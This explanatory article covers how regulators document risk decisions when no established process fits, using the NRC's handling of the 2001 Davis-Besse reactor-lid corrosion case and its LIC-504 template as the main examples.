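# How regulators document risk decisions on new technologies when no established process applies

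## What a risk decision record contains and why regulators keep one

Regulators are public bodies that decide whether and how people may use something that could do harm, such as a reactor, an aircraft, a drug or an industrial chemical. Most of their decisions follow a set procedure. An applicant submits test results, staff compare them with limits fixed in advance, and the product passes or fails. When a new technology or an unexpected hazard appears, officials have no suitable procedure to follow but still have to allow, restrict or stop something, sometimes within days.

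A decision record is a document in which a regulator states a decision, the reasons for it, the evidence used and the limits of that evidence. Nuclear regulators have detailed rules for such records, and regulators of aircraft, medical devices and chemicals keep their own versions. Risk decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are newer, and governments have no agreed probabilities or limits on which to base them.

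Sometimes no procedure exists. Inspectors may find an unforeseen kind of damage in machines that are already running, for example. An emergent issue is a hazard like this one, which new information reveals and existing requirements may not cover. In other cases a procedure exists but its criteria do not fit. A battery test standard may be based on the chemistry its drafters knew, while the applicant proposes a different one. This second situation is probably more dangerous, because a product can pass every required test and then fail in a way the tests don't cover. In both situations, officials have to record what method the staff used instead. When a procedure exists but does not fit, they also have to explain why the usual criterion is a poor guide and what replaced it.

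The reader of a risk decision record needs to know what drove the decision, what the limits of the analysis are and how uncertain it is. The driving factors are the considerations that mattered most in accepting or rejecting an option. The limits are the hazards that staff did not study, the data they lacked and the conditions under which their model no longer holds. To judge the uncertainty within those limits, the reader needs to know which figures and assumptions could be wrong, by how much, and whether the decision would change if they were.

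The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches its staff to weigh risks in *Guidance for Integrating Risk Insights into NRC Decisions* (2021) with the example of deciding whether to commute to work by bicycle to get more exercise. The guide rates a fall as high in consequence and medium in likelihood. Protective gear lowers the consequence to medium, and a route with bike lanes lowers the likelihood to low. Suppose the commuter decides to ride and writes a short record. It lists the exercise and the bike lanes as the driving factors, and it notes that the analysis covers only dry weather, not winter. It also notes that the "low" rating rests on the commuter's impression, formed on two Sunday mornings, that drivers keep out of the lane. That last entry is more useful than the rating itself because it lets a spouse, or the commuter later, see what to check.

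The same guide says that higher risk requires more documentation. It also advises staff to agree on what "low", "medium" and "high" mean before using the words, and to settle early who the decision authority is. This is the person or body with the final say, as distinct from the staff who analyse the problem. LIC-504, the NRC's template for reactor issues that no established process covers, turns this general advice into a set form.

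### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers describe a risk by answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The NRC calls this the "risk triplet". It also has its staff ask what can go right, because otherwise they might never adopt a new idea. Staff answer the questions once without any protective measures and again with them, so that a reader can see how much of the claimed safety depends on the measures working.

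Keeping the answers separate matters because very different risks can be reduced to the same single figure. A hazard that kills one person every year has the same average death toll as one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years, but few governments would treat them alike. With a new technology, officials may be able to describe the scenario and the consequence quite well but have no idea of the likelihood. A record with a separate place for each answer shows that the likelihood is missing.

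Where equipment has a track record, analysts can put numbers on the triplet by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of failures into the frequency of accidents. Take an invented plant that loses its outside power supply once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts, a probability of 0.02. Assume that the reactor core overheats if the outside supply and both generators fail. If one generator's failure has no bearing on the other's, the frequency of this accident is

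0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year,

or once in 50,000 years. A real PRA contains a great many such sequences. Adding up all those that end with damage to the core gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of reactor core damage accidents per reactor per year. The regulator can compare that sum with an acceptance criterion, a limit fixed in advance. At the NRC the comparison does not settle the matter alone: staff also consider safety margins, compliance with existing rules and defence in depth, which is the practice of layering protections so that no single failure leads to an accident.

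A frequency of once in 50,000 years is less certain than it sounds. Part of the uncertainty is chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. For example, no amount of study can determine whether a storm will bring down the power lines this year. The frequency already accounts for this kind of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Suppose the failure rate of 1 in 50 comes from one failure in 50 test starts. Generators with a true failure rate of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 20 could easily produce that result. The first rate gives an accident once in 200,000 years and the second once in 8,000 years, a 25-fold difference. A few hundred more test starts would narrow that range.

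Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model leaves out. It is also a lack of knowledge, but analysts treat it separately because better data on the items in the model do not reduce it. In the invented plant, both generators might draw on the same fuel tank. If bad fuel stops both of them once in 1,000 attempts, that sequence adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 accidents a year, more than twice the original total. Nothing in the first calculation reveals this omission, and testing each generator ten thousand more times with clean fuel would make the total more precise but still too low.

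Defence in depth is partly a hedge against omitted scenarios, since an extra barrier can stop accidents that nobody modelled. Such omissions are likely to be the largest worry with a new technology, because analysts base their scenarios mostly on past failures, and a new technology has few.

### What US law requires in writing

A court may overturn a decision that an agency cannot explain. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US federal agencies act, lets judges set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", and the Supreme Court has interpreted this to require agencies to give reasons.

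The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had revoked a rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach, and NHTSA found that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. The Supreme Court sent the matter back to the agency. NHTSA had not written a single sentence about an airbags-only rule, and all nine justices agreed that doubts about detachable belts were no reason to give up on airbags, which the agency itself still considered effective.

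The Court split five to four on the belts, over how much an agency has to write when the data are thin. The majority accepted that serious uncertainty can justify revoking a rule. It even agreed that NHTSA could discount surveys in which belt use had more than doubled, because the cars in those surveys would not start until the occupants buckled up and their buyers were unusual. But NHTSA had not considered inertia. Once someone reattaches an automatic belt, it keeps working until someone detaches it again, and 20 to 50 percent of motorists already wore belts on some occasions. The agency had to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and merely reciting "substantial uncertainty" did not do that. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, found the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate, since NHTSA had expected a small increase and judged it not worth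 the cost. He is right that the agency explained how it read the evidence. But the majority's standard is more useful to anyone drafting a record, because it directs them to the particular mechanism that could have changed the answer.

Lawyers defending the revocation also raised problems with airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court would not consider these arguments because NHTSA had not given them when it acted. That rule predates the Administrative Procedure Act and comes from *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had restricted what a holding company's managers could gain from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the order, and that it did not matter that the Commission might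 have made other findings that would. Under the opinion, an agency need not justify its decision "in any particular manner", as long as the record shows grounds that can sustain it.

*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeal courts may affirm a lower court's judgment even when its reasons were wrong. Only agencies must defend their decisions on the reasons they relied on at the time. The record an agency writes before a decision therefore matters far more than any later defence of it.

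The duty is limited, however. A court can compel an agency to produce a reasoned record, but the agency may then make the same decision as before. After losing in 1943, the Commission reconsidered, changed its rationale and reached the same result, and the Supreme Court let the order stand in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). Judges check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error, but they may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, as the Supreme Court repeated in a 1974 case about trucking licences.

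For major regulations, the White House asks for more numerical analysis. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives guidance on weighing a rule's costs and benefits in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should analyze uncertainty more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. They should at least describe the main uncertainties, then test how the result changes when they vary an assumption. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they should also work out a probability distribution of costs and benefits. Several studies have examined how far agencies comply.

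OMB replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 in November 2023, but the replacement lasted little more than a year. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, treats the 2003 version as the one in use. The circular's reach has also grown. Independent agencies, including the NRC, used to issue rules without OMB review, but the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) required them to start submitting their rules by 21 April 2025.

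OMB's 2003 circular is weakest where regulators of new technologies most need guidance, in cases where nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) criticises the circular as vague about these cases and doubts that it was state of the art even when OMB issued it. The circular also covers only regulations, so it does not apply to an urgent order about one reactor or one product.

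Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, is broader. The Commerce Department describes it as mandating rigorous, transparent and reproducible practice across agencies. Federal employees who use scientific information in a decision must "transparently acknowledge and document uncertainties", including how uncertainty carries through any models they use. They must also be open about how likely their assumptions are, and should rely on highly unlikely or overly precautionary ones only where the law requires it or they are relevant to the agency's action. The order has no rule for scenarios whose likelihood nobody can estimate, as is usually the case with a new hazard.

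The order also has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover the non-scientific parts of a decision, so officials need not document why a given level of risk is tolerable. For national security matters, the head of the agency decides whether the order applies. Nobody can sue to enforce it, and complaints go to an internal process under a senior political appointee. The order is more explicit about uncertainty than *State Farm*, but agencies can ignore it much more easily.

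An agency can also use uncertainty as a reason to say less. In a rule of 15 January 2026 on emissions from combustion turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) recounts. The EPA said that comparing such values with the costs of control conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. It continued to quantify the emissions and said it was considering other techniques. Publishing a range would have fixed any false precision in the old figures and still given readers an estimate they could dispute.

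### What a record is good for

The first use of a record is to inform the person who decides. A director who sees only "once in 50,000 years" has little to ask about, but one who reads that the staff assumed the generators would fail independently, and did not examine the fuel supply, can ask for a second tank or a week's delay. This works only if the staff write down these limits before the director decides. *Chenery* does not stop officials from deciding first and then writing sound reasons before they sign.

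A record also lets other people check the work if it includes the key technical inputs, which are the facts, measurements or model results the staff needed to reach their conclusion. An outside engineer who has the test data can redo the calculation with a failure rate of 1 in 20. Executive Order 14303 directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information as far as practicable, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. Those exceptions will probably matter most for new products, because their makers hold much of the evidence.

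Finally, officials can use a record to correct a decision later. The NRC advises its staff to prepare contingency plans and to be ready to change course. That requires performance monitoring, which means checking after a decision whether its assumptions hold, so staff need to know what those assumptions were. An inspector who finds water in the plant's fuel tank will know which decision to reopen if the record lists clean fuel as an assumption, but will probably just order a new filter if the record gives only the final frequency.

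## The Davis-Besse shutdown decision of 2001

In November 2001 the NRC had to decide whether the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio could run for a few more weeks before an inspection. The agency had no procedure for such a decision and wrote down very little about how it made this one. Most of what outsiders know comes from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO-04-415, 2004) reconstructs the decision from emails, notes, briefing slides and interviews.

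### Cracked nozzles and a deadline

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure cools the core inside a thick steel vessel. The vessel is closed by an 80-ton steel lid, six inches thick. In 2001, 69 vertical tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, most of them for control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water that leaks out usually flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind as a dry powder, which does not harm steel. But if the acid stays wet, it becomes concentrated and can eat away about four inches of steel a year.

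The nozzle alloy tends to crack. A crack along the length of a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but one that runs around it can break the nozzle off and let coolant escape through the hole. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect by 31 December 2001, which required shutting down, or explain why they could safely wait.

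Only two of the reactors most at risk missed the deadline. The operator of D.C. Cook unit 2 asked for two extra weeks, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had already been off for about a month in the autumn. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling at the end of March 2002.

NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had cracks running around a nozzle. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's operating rules forbade any leak from the reactor's pressure boundary. According to GAO, however, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown on that ground, and it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. In reply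 to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) said that nobody had raised a legal objection to an order and that it had not cited a lack of legal grounds as its reason for holding back.

### From draft order to agreement

Staff borrowed Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC had written for requests to change a plant's licence. Applied to Davis-Besse, its five principles required the plant to meet the inspection rules, keep enough defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the core damage frequency (CDF) and monitor the lid and nozzles. The guide has no ranking of the principles and no instructions for handling a plant that fails some of them.

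In mid-September staff concluded that Davis-Besse met the inspection rules but failed the other four principles. The rules let an operator comply without removing the insulation above the lid, and so without seeing every nozzle. Staff therefore could not vouch for defence in depth, margins or monitoring, and they found the estimated risk close to unacceptable and highly uncertain. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December because a potentially hazardous condition might exist. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut only once before, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep on duty.

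At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. NRC managers asked staff whether they were worried about the plant running until then. Some were, but none said a nozzle was likely to break off. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

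FirstEnergy's offer was weaker than it looked. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. NRC staff did expect the dedicated operator to reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay, the NRC learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties.

### The risk estimate

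Staff multiplied two figures. They put the frequency of a nozzle breaking off and causing a loss of coolant at 0.02 a year, and the probability that such an accident would damage the core at 0.0027:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or about once in 18,500 years. Seven weeks is 0.13 of a year, which gives a probability of 0.000007. Staff rounded this down to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

The 0.0027 figure came from FirstEnergy and was close to the one in an independent study for the NRC. The 0.02 figure is much harder to defend. Three academic engineers whom GAO hired as consultants found that FirstEnergy had estimated 0.0026 for the same quantity. NRC staff used the company's crack growth rates but gave it less credit for past inspections, and got 0.034. An analyst then cut this to 0.02 to reflect a "best estimate", and in 2004 the NRC could offer no fuller explanation. Agency documents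 attributed the resulting seven-week probability to a specialist at Argonne National Laboratory, but his own numbers did not match it.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC would normally refuse a change that adds 0.00001 or more to a plant's annual core damage frequency (CDF). The estimated increase at Davis-Besse was more than five times that, enough to roughly double the plant's existing CDF. The NRC disputed this comparison. It said it had never considered letting the plant run for a year, so the increase should be averaged over the year, with seven weeks of added risk and none for the rest. The average was about 0.000005 per year, which the agency considered acceptable.

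The NRC's argument has some force, because a short exposure is less risky than a long one, but averaging over a year can make almost any brief hazard acceptable: a risk 100 times the limit would pass if it lasted three days. The NRC had a separate limit for relaxing a plant's operating rules, a probability of 0.0000005, and the estimate was ten times higher. The agency replied that this limit applies only to equipment temporarily out of service. Nobody recorded in 2001 why the estimate was acceptable, and GAO found no evidence that the NRC had used the annual average before February 2004, by which time the consultants had challenged the original figure.

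Staff also did not analyse the uncertainty in the estimate. They later told the consultants that their results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. The consultants thought the true uncertainty was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

The biggest error came from completeness uncertainty. The NRC's calculation covered only cracks running around a nozzle. It left out cracks along the nozzle, which can leak for years, and corrosion, because staff assumed that escaping acid would dry into harmless powder. Inspectors at the plant had seen warning signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times, and filters in the radiation monitors were collecting rust. The inspectors did not know what these signs meant, and no specialist who might have understood them heard about them.

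Officials also disagreed about how much the estimate mattered. One who knew the cracking data thought they were too limited for a good probabilistic decision and wanted the plant shut by the end of December. Others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. Another ignored the estimate and still recommended accepting the offer. In its reply, the NRC said its fracture specialists had given more weight to the remaining strength of cracked nozzles, and it called this mix of calculation and engineering judgement a strength. Such a mix can help only if someone states how much weight the calculation and the judgement each received, and nobody did so here.

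### What staff wrote down

The NRC's rules required staff to document the data, methods and reasons behind a decision, including an oral one, in enough detail for "proper scrutiny" by outside agencies. GAO found no record of the meeting at which the agency decided to let the plant run past December, and no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer affected the five principles. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS, quotes the staff's judgement that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until 16 February, but the quoted statement gives no reason for that conclusion.

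The NRC promised to send FirstEnergy a written assessment in the near future but sent it a year later, on 3 December 2002. By the NRC's own account, it wrote the assessment only because an internal task force had noticed that none existed. In it, staff concluded that the plant had enough defence in depth because all three barriers against a release of radiation were "intact and reliable", although they had by then known for nine months that one of the barriers had a hole in it. They were presumably recording what they had believed in 2001, but because they wrote the document so late, nobody can be sure which reasons mattered at the time.

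Even the main reasons for the decision are disputed. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute either side.

### The cavity and the later risk estimate

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, roughly the damage that NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the lid's six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

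Inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. FirstEnergy's risk analysis had excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the lid as not susceptible to circumferential cracks, but the three nozzles that cracked right through were in the centre.

It is uncertain how close the lining came to bursting. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months. The reactor operated at 2,185 pounds per square inch, and a contractor for FirstEnergy calculated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000. But according to GAO's consultants, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a spare lid with a similar cavity machined into it, the lid burst once at 2,700 pounds per square inch and once at 2,000.

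The NRC later calculated that the damage had added 0.006 to the reactor's probability of core damage over one year, according to Weerakkody's NRC staff paper, *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault*. If a thousand reactors had run for a year in that condition, about six more than usual would have suffered core damage. The agency classes an event as a "significant precursor" to an accident if it adds at least 0.001 to this probability, and the Davis-Besse figure was six times that threshold.

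The fair comparison for the later figure, 0.006, is the annual figure from 2001, 0.000054, which was less than a hundredth as large. If the risk were spread evenly over the year, the seven-week delay would account for only about 0.0008 of the 0.006, or a 1 in 1,300 chance, but the final weeks were probably riskier than average because the cavity was growing.

### GAO's findings and the NRC's reply

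GAO concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. It did not condemn the decision itself, given how little the NRC knew and that no accident followed. It said the lack of records made it impossible to judge whether the decision was reasonable. Its consultants argued that a proper risk analysis would have shown clearly that the plant should shut down promptly. Their argument involves some hindsight, but an industry institute had published relevant test results on corrosion in 1998. An NRC official said the agency had not considered them because the institute never formally submitted the report. The institute replied that the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

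Two of GAO's five recommendations concerned the decision process and the risk estimates:

- The NRC should write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, including the steps to follow, the safety factors to consider, the weight of each and the standard of evidence.
- It should make sure that decision makers receive risk estimates with their uncertainties and assumptions fully defined and documented, and should tell them how to weigh such estimates against other safety factors.

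The NRC rejected the first recommendation. It said its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases, and that its most senior managers should decide the rare unclear ones after consulting experts. The Davis-Besse decision was made much as the NRC described, and it is hard to see why the rare cases should be the ones without a procedure. The agency did not reject the recommendation on risk estimates, though it defended its own figure. It also blamed FirstEnergy, which had a legal duty to supply complete and accurate information. NRC staff had understood that workers had cleaned the lid during earlier shutdowns, and the six similar plants with leaks had shown no corrosion.

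Despite its objection, the NRC later wrote its LIC-504 template in response to both recommendations, as Weerakkody recounts.

### Would a better record have changed the decision?

A written list of assumptions would almost certainly not have revealed the cavity. Staff can list only the assumptions they know they are making, and nobody at headquarters was thinking about a corroded lid. At most, they could have written that leaking acid would dry out harmlessly. That was a key assumption, meaning that replacing it with a reasonable alternative could change the result. Writing it down might have prompted a reader to ask the inspectors what they had seen, but only if that reader already knew that wet acid attacks steel.

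A better record could well have changed the shutdown date. In September staff had found that the plant failed four of five principles. To justify the delay in writing, they would have had to explain what had changed since then, and a temperature cut of seven degrees would have been a weak explanation. They would also have had to set a limit for the risk estimate before accepting it. Managers determined to avoid an order could still have written a justification for the same decision, as agencies sometimes do after losing in court. The gain would also have been modest, because the danger had been building for years and an earlier date would have shortened it by only seven weeks. As the NRC pointed out, a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion.

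The NRC considered the monitoring principle irrelevant to a decision that would last only about six weeks. But staff were counting on the dedicated operator. If they had listed the operator as a condition of the delay, an inspector could have checked in December, while the plant was still running, whether anyone had been given the job.

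## The nuclear regulator's template for issues without a process

LIC-504 is the NRC's response to GAO's report. The NRC issued the first version for trial use in October 2005, tested it in a tabletop exercise in 2006 and put it into regular use in February 2007. The NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020) is Revision 5, which took effect on 9 March 2020 with a certification date of 9 March 2025. It is unclear whether the NRC has renewed it since, or how the agency's reforms of 2025 and 2026 have affected it.

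GAO had asked for a procedure that fixed the weight of each safety factor. The NRC did not fix weights because it considered the inputs to such decisions too different to combine by formula. Instead, it asked staff to document each input clearly enough for the decision authority to see what it contributed. The NRC also excluded from LIC-504 any advice to managers on how to decide, so two directors could follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions from the same well-prepared file.

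### When staff use it

Staff generally turn to LIC-504 when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is more likely than they thought, or when no other NRC process covers the problem. The information usually comes from US or foreign operating experience or from an inspection. Anyone in the office that regulates power reactors can propose an analysis, but a division director has to approve it because it takes up staff time. The team must include at least one specialist in the problem and one qualified risk analyst.

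In 2013, for example, staff used the procedure to judge whether it would be an immediate safety concern to restart the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska before they had finished studying its flood risk. In 2018 they used it to decide whether a possible failure of sleeves in the control rod drives called for prompt inspections or whether the inspections could wait for planned outages.

By 2020 staff were also using LIC-504 for problems that other procedures covered, to help them choose among the responses those procedures allowed. The NRC accepted this practice in Revision 5, provided that nobody used LIC-504 to avoid a higher-ranking procedure. An order to shut a plant still has to go through the agency's separate process for orders. If staff conclude that a plant must shut down at once, managers can suspend the LIC-504 analysis so it does not delay the order.

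### Deciding whether to act at once

The team first decides whether the NRC must act immediately. Staff look for badly weakened defence in depth, a loss of safety margin that affects the whole plant, and a conditional core damage frequency (the frequency with the problem present) of about 1 in 1,000 a year or more.

An issue that adds less than 1 in a million a year to the CDF may count as having very low safety significance. Staff can then leave the procedure early, but only if the issue has barely reduced defence in depth and safety margins. Their calculation should err towards overstating the risk, because small risks can accumulate. In Revision 5, the NRC raised this threshold tenfold, from 1 in 10 million, to match its other guidance.

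Take again the invented plant that loses its outside power 0.05 times a year and has two backup generators, each with a 0.02 probability of failing to start. Suppose inspectors find a defect that raises this probability to 0.2 in both. The conditional core damage frequency is then

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002 per year,

or 1 in 500, and staff would have to consider a shutdown order. If only one generator has the defect, the figure is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0002. That is a fifth of the guide for immediate action, but the increase over the plant's normal 0.00002 is still 180 times the threshold for very low significance. The two thresholds are a factor of a thousand apart. For issues that fall between them, LIC-504 has a chart that matches possible responses to the size of the increase, and the decision authority has wide discretion.

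Staff often do not know how much a defect raises the probability of failure. They can then try a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst case. Here, the worst case is that the defective generator never starts, which gives a frequency of 0.05 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.001. If that frequency were far below the guide value of 1 in 1,000, staff could stop there. Because it equals the guide value, they need better data on the defect.

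Staff decide whether immediate action is needed by looking at how much the risk temporarily rises. They consider how long the rise will last only afterwards, for example when they decide how much time to give an operator to get back into compliance. The NRC's 2004 argument, that seven weeks of added risk at Davis-Besse looked small when averaged over a year, therefore doesn't apply at this first stage. Even so, applying the numerical guide would not have led to a shutdown of Davis-Besse in 2001, because staff estimated that the plant's CDF had roughly doubled to about 0.0001 a year, a tenth of the guide. The case for a shutdown would have had to rest on defence in depth and safety margins, for which LIC-504 has no numbers.

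The NRC's guidelines for this first question also include the effects on public confidence in nuclear power and on the agency's own reputation. These are poor grounds for judging whether a reactor is dangerous, but a manager who considers them should probably write them down.

If the team thinks the NRC must act, it has to tell management as soon as practical. Whether or not it finds a need to act, it has one month from the start of the procedure to document its reasons. At Davis-Besse, the written assessment took a year.

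### Seven steps at three levels of detail

After the check for immediate danger, staff work through seven steps, going back to earlier ones when they need more information:

1. Describe the issue, including the equipment and human actions it affects and the requirements it may breach.
2. Define the options and the criteria for accepting or rejecting each one.
3. Assess each option, as far as possible against the five principles that staff had borrowed for Davis-Besse.
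4. Combine the assessments, choose a recommendation and decide what to monitor.
5. Brief the decision authority.
6. Document the final decision and the reasons for it.
7. Tell the people whom the decision affects.

In Step 2, staff choose their criteria before they assess the options. This matters because in 2001 nobody recorded in advance how large a risk would be acceptable. But staff may revisit earlier steps, and LIC-504 has no rule against changing the criteria after seeing the results.

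How much staff write depends on which of three approaches they take. In the simplified approach, managers have already chosen a response or narrowed the choice to two, and the team has three months to check the managers' judgement and write a short memo. The approach for issues the team finds to be of very low significance also allows three months. The standard approach allows nine months to compare several options and summarise the merits of each.

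The detailed approach allows a year. It is meant for decisions that involve large uncertainties or that Congress, state governments or the public are likely to scrutinise. Staff need management approval to use it, and must document whether their methods and data were adequate for each analysis. All these deadlines apply to the written reasons, since fixing the problem may take much longer. Staff can miss a deadline if they are still waiting for critical information.

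### Applying the five principles to an unplanned risk

The NRC wrote the five principles for operators' requests to change a sound plant. In an emergent issue, no operator has requested a change and the plant may no longer be sound, so staff apply the principles differently.

The first principle is compliance with the rules. The NRC presumes that a plant which complies is safe enough. An unforeseen hazard can rebut that presumption, but NRC staff must then prove that the existing rules fall short. For a licence change, the operator has to persuade the NRC. This difference matters most when there is little evidence, because a plant that meets the rules keeps running while staff look for proof.

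Staff assume that the plant had enough defence in depth before the issue arose and ask how much it has lost. They may accept a stopgap that they would reject as a permanent fix. When they assess safety margins, they consider the point at which a part would actually fail as well as the stricter limit in the engineering code. They also look for cliff-edge effects, in which a small change suddenly makes things much worse. For example, floodwater outside a barrier does little harm until it rises the last inch and spills over.

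The total risk matters as well as the increase. A worksheet in the appendices warns against calculating an annual accident frequency for a pressure boundary that is actively degrading. Analysts should instead estimate the probability of an accident within the period in question. In 2001 NRC staff had used the method the worksheet warns against. They scaled an annual rate of nozzle failures down to seven weeks, as if the cracks would not worsen during that time.

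The last principle is monitoring, which the NRC regards as a critical defence against uncertainty. A check needs a clear criterion and something staff can measure, and must give warning early enough for someone to act. Staff may want monitoring even for an issue of very low significance if the damage could grow.

LIC-504 is weaker on completeness uncertainty. If the PRA does not include the affected equipment, staff are supposed to find a substitute in the model. This works for a known part with a known defect, but not for damage that nobody suspects, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

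The NRC's definition of a key assumption has a similar gap because it depends on whether a reasonable alternative exists. An alternative counts as reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's. A new technology may have no settled body of specialists, so on a strict reading, a team could report that its choice of model involved no key assumptions even though nobody had yet worked out the alternatives.

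### The assessment form

In the detailed approach, staff can fill in a form called Table D-1 for each option. At the top they describe the option and mark it as preferred, acceptable or not acceptable. The rest of the form has four columns.

Staff enter the driving factors in the first column. They need to list only one for an unacceptable option, because failing a single principle rules it out. An acceptable option must meet all the principles, and if several options do, staff can use one principle to choose between them.

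The second column is for the key technical inputs behind each driving factor. For example, if staff want to let a reactor run while the operator monitors a damaged part, they need to know how bad the damage is, how fast it is growing and whether the monitoring would catch it in time.

In the third column, staff judge whether each input is valid and applies to the case. They can skip this for plain facts, but not for anything they inferred or got from a model. For example, they need to say much more about a crack growth rate taken from another plant than about the measured length of a crack.

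In the fourth column, staff record how confident they are in their assessment of the driving factor, given the uncertainty in the inputs. This column is separate because staff can be confident in a conclusion even when an input is uncertain. For example, if a part would last 20 years at the estimated growth rate, staff can be confident that it will last until spring, even if that rate could be wrong by a factor of two.

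The form did not exist in 2001. If it had, two rows for the option of running Davis-Besse until 16 February 2002 might have looked like this:

| Driving factor | Key technical input | How well the input represents the plant | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase in risk | A nozzle breaks off 0.02 times a year | Staff inferred 0.034 from the operator's crack growth rates, then cut it to 0.02 as a "best estimate" | Low |
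| Defence in depth | The steel lid is sound | Staff assumed this; the operator had not recently inspected every nozzle | Low |

Staff could still have marked the option as acceptable, but a manager would have seen the two "low" entries beside that mark before deciding.

### The final record, departures from advice and dissent

Whatever the approach, staff should record the issue, the options, the reasons for the recommendation, the people involved and the decision itself. A decision to do nothing needs reasons too. In the detailed approach they should add:

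- insights from the decision authority
- how the various factors entered into the decision
- key or influential assumptions
- factors that the technical analysis did not consider
- contingencies, and any later points at which someone must decide again
- monitoring specific to the decision

For a new hazard, the most useful entry is probably the list of factors left out of the analysis, because it comes as close as a record can to showing completeness uncertainty. Unfortunately, the NRC lists this entry only under the detailed approach, although a hazard with large uncertainties should qualify for that approach.

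Before the decision, staff write a briefing document for the decision authority. The NRC wants the document to explain causes, assumptions and uncertainties in words, with fewer numerical details, and considers slides insufficient. Staff should present their preferred option first. This advice seems at odds with a warning to managers elsewhere in LIC-504 about anchoring, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever one hears first.

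The decision authority may reject the recommendation. Under the standard and detailed approaches, a manager who does so should give a "fairly detailed" basis. The NRC says it does not intend to second-guess the manager, and cites GAO's report as the reason for wanting a record that others can examine. The requirement makes sense because a manager who accepts the recommendation can rely on the staff's analysis, but after a rejection the file mostly supports a different decision from the one the manager made. Without a separate explanation, a later reader would find arguments for a shutdown followed by permission to run, much as at Davis-Besse.

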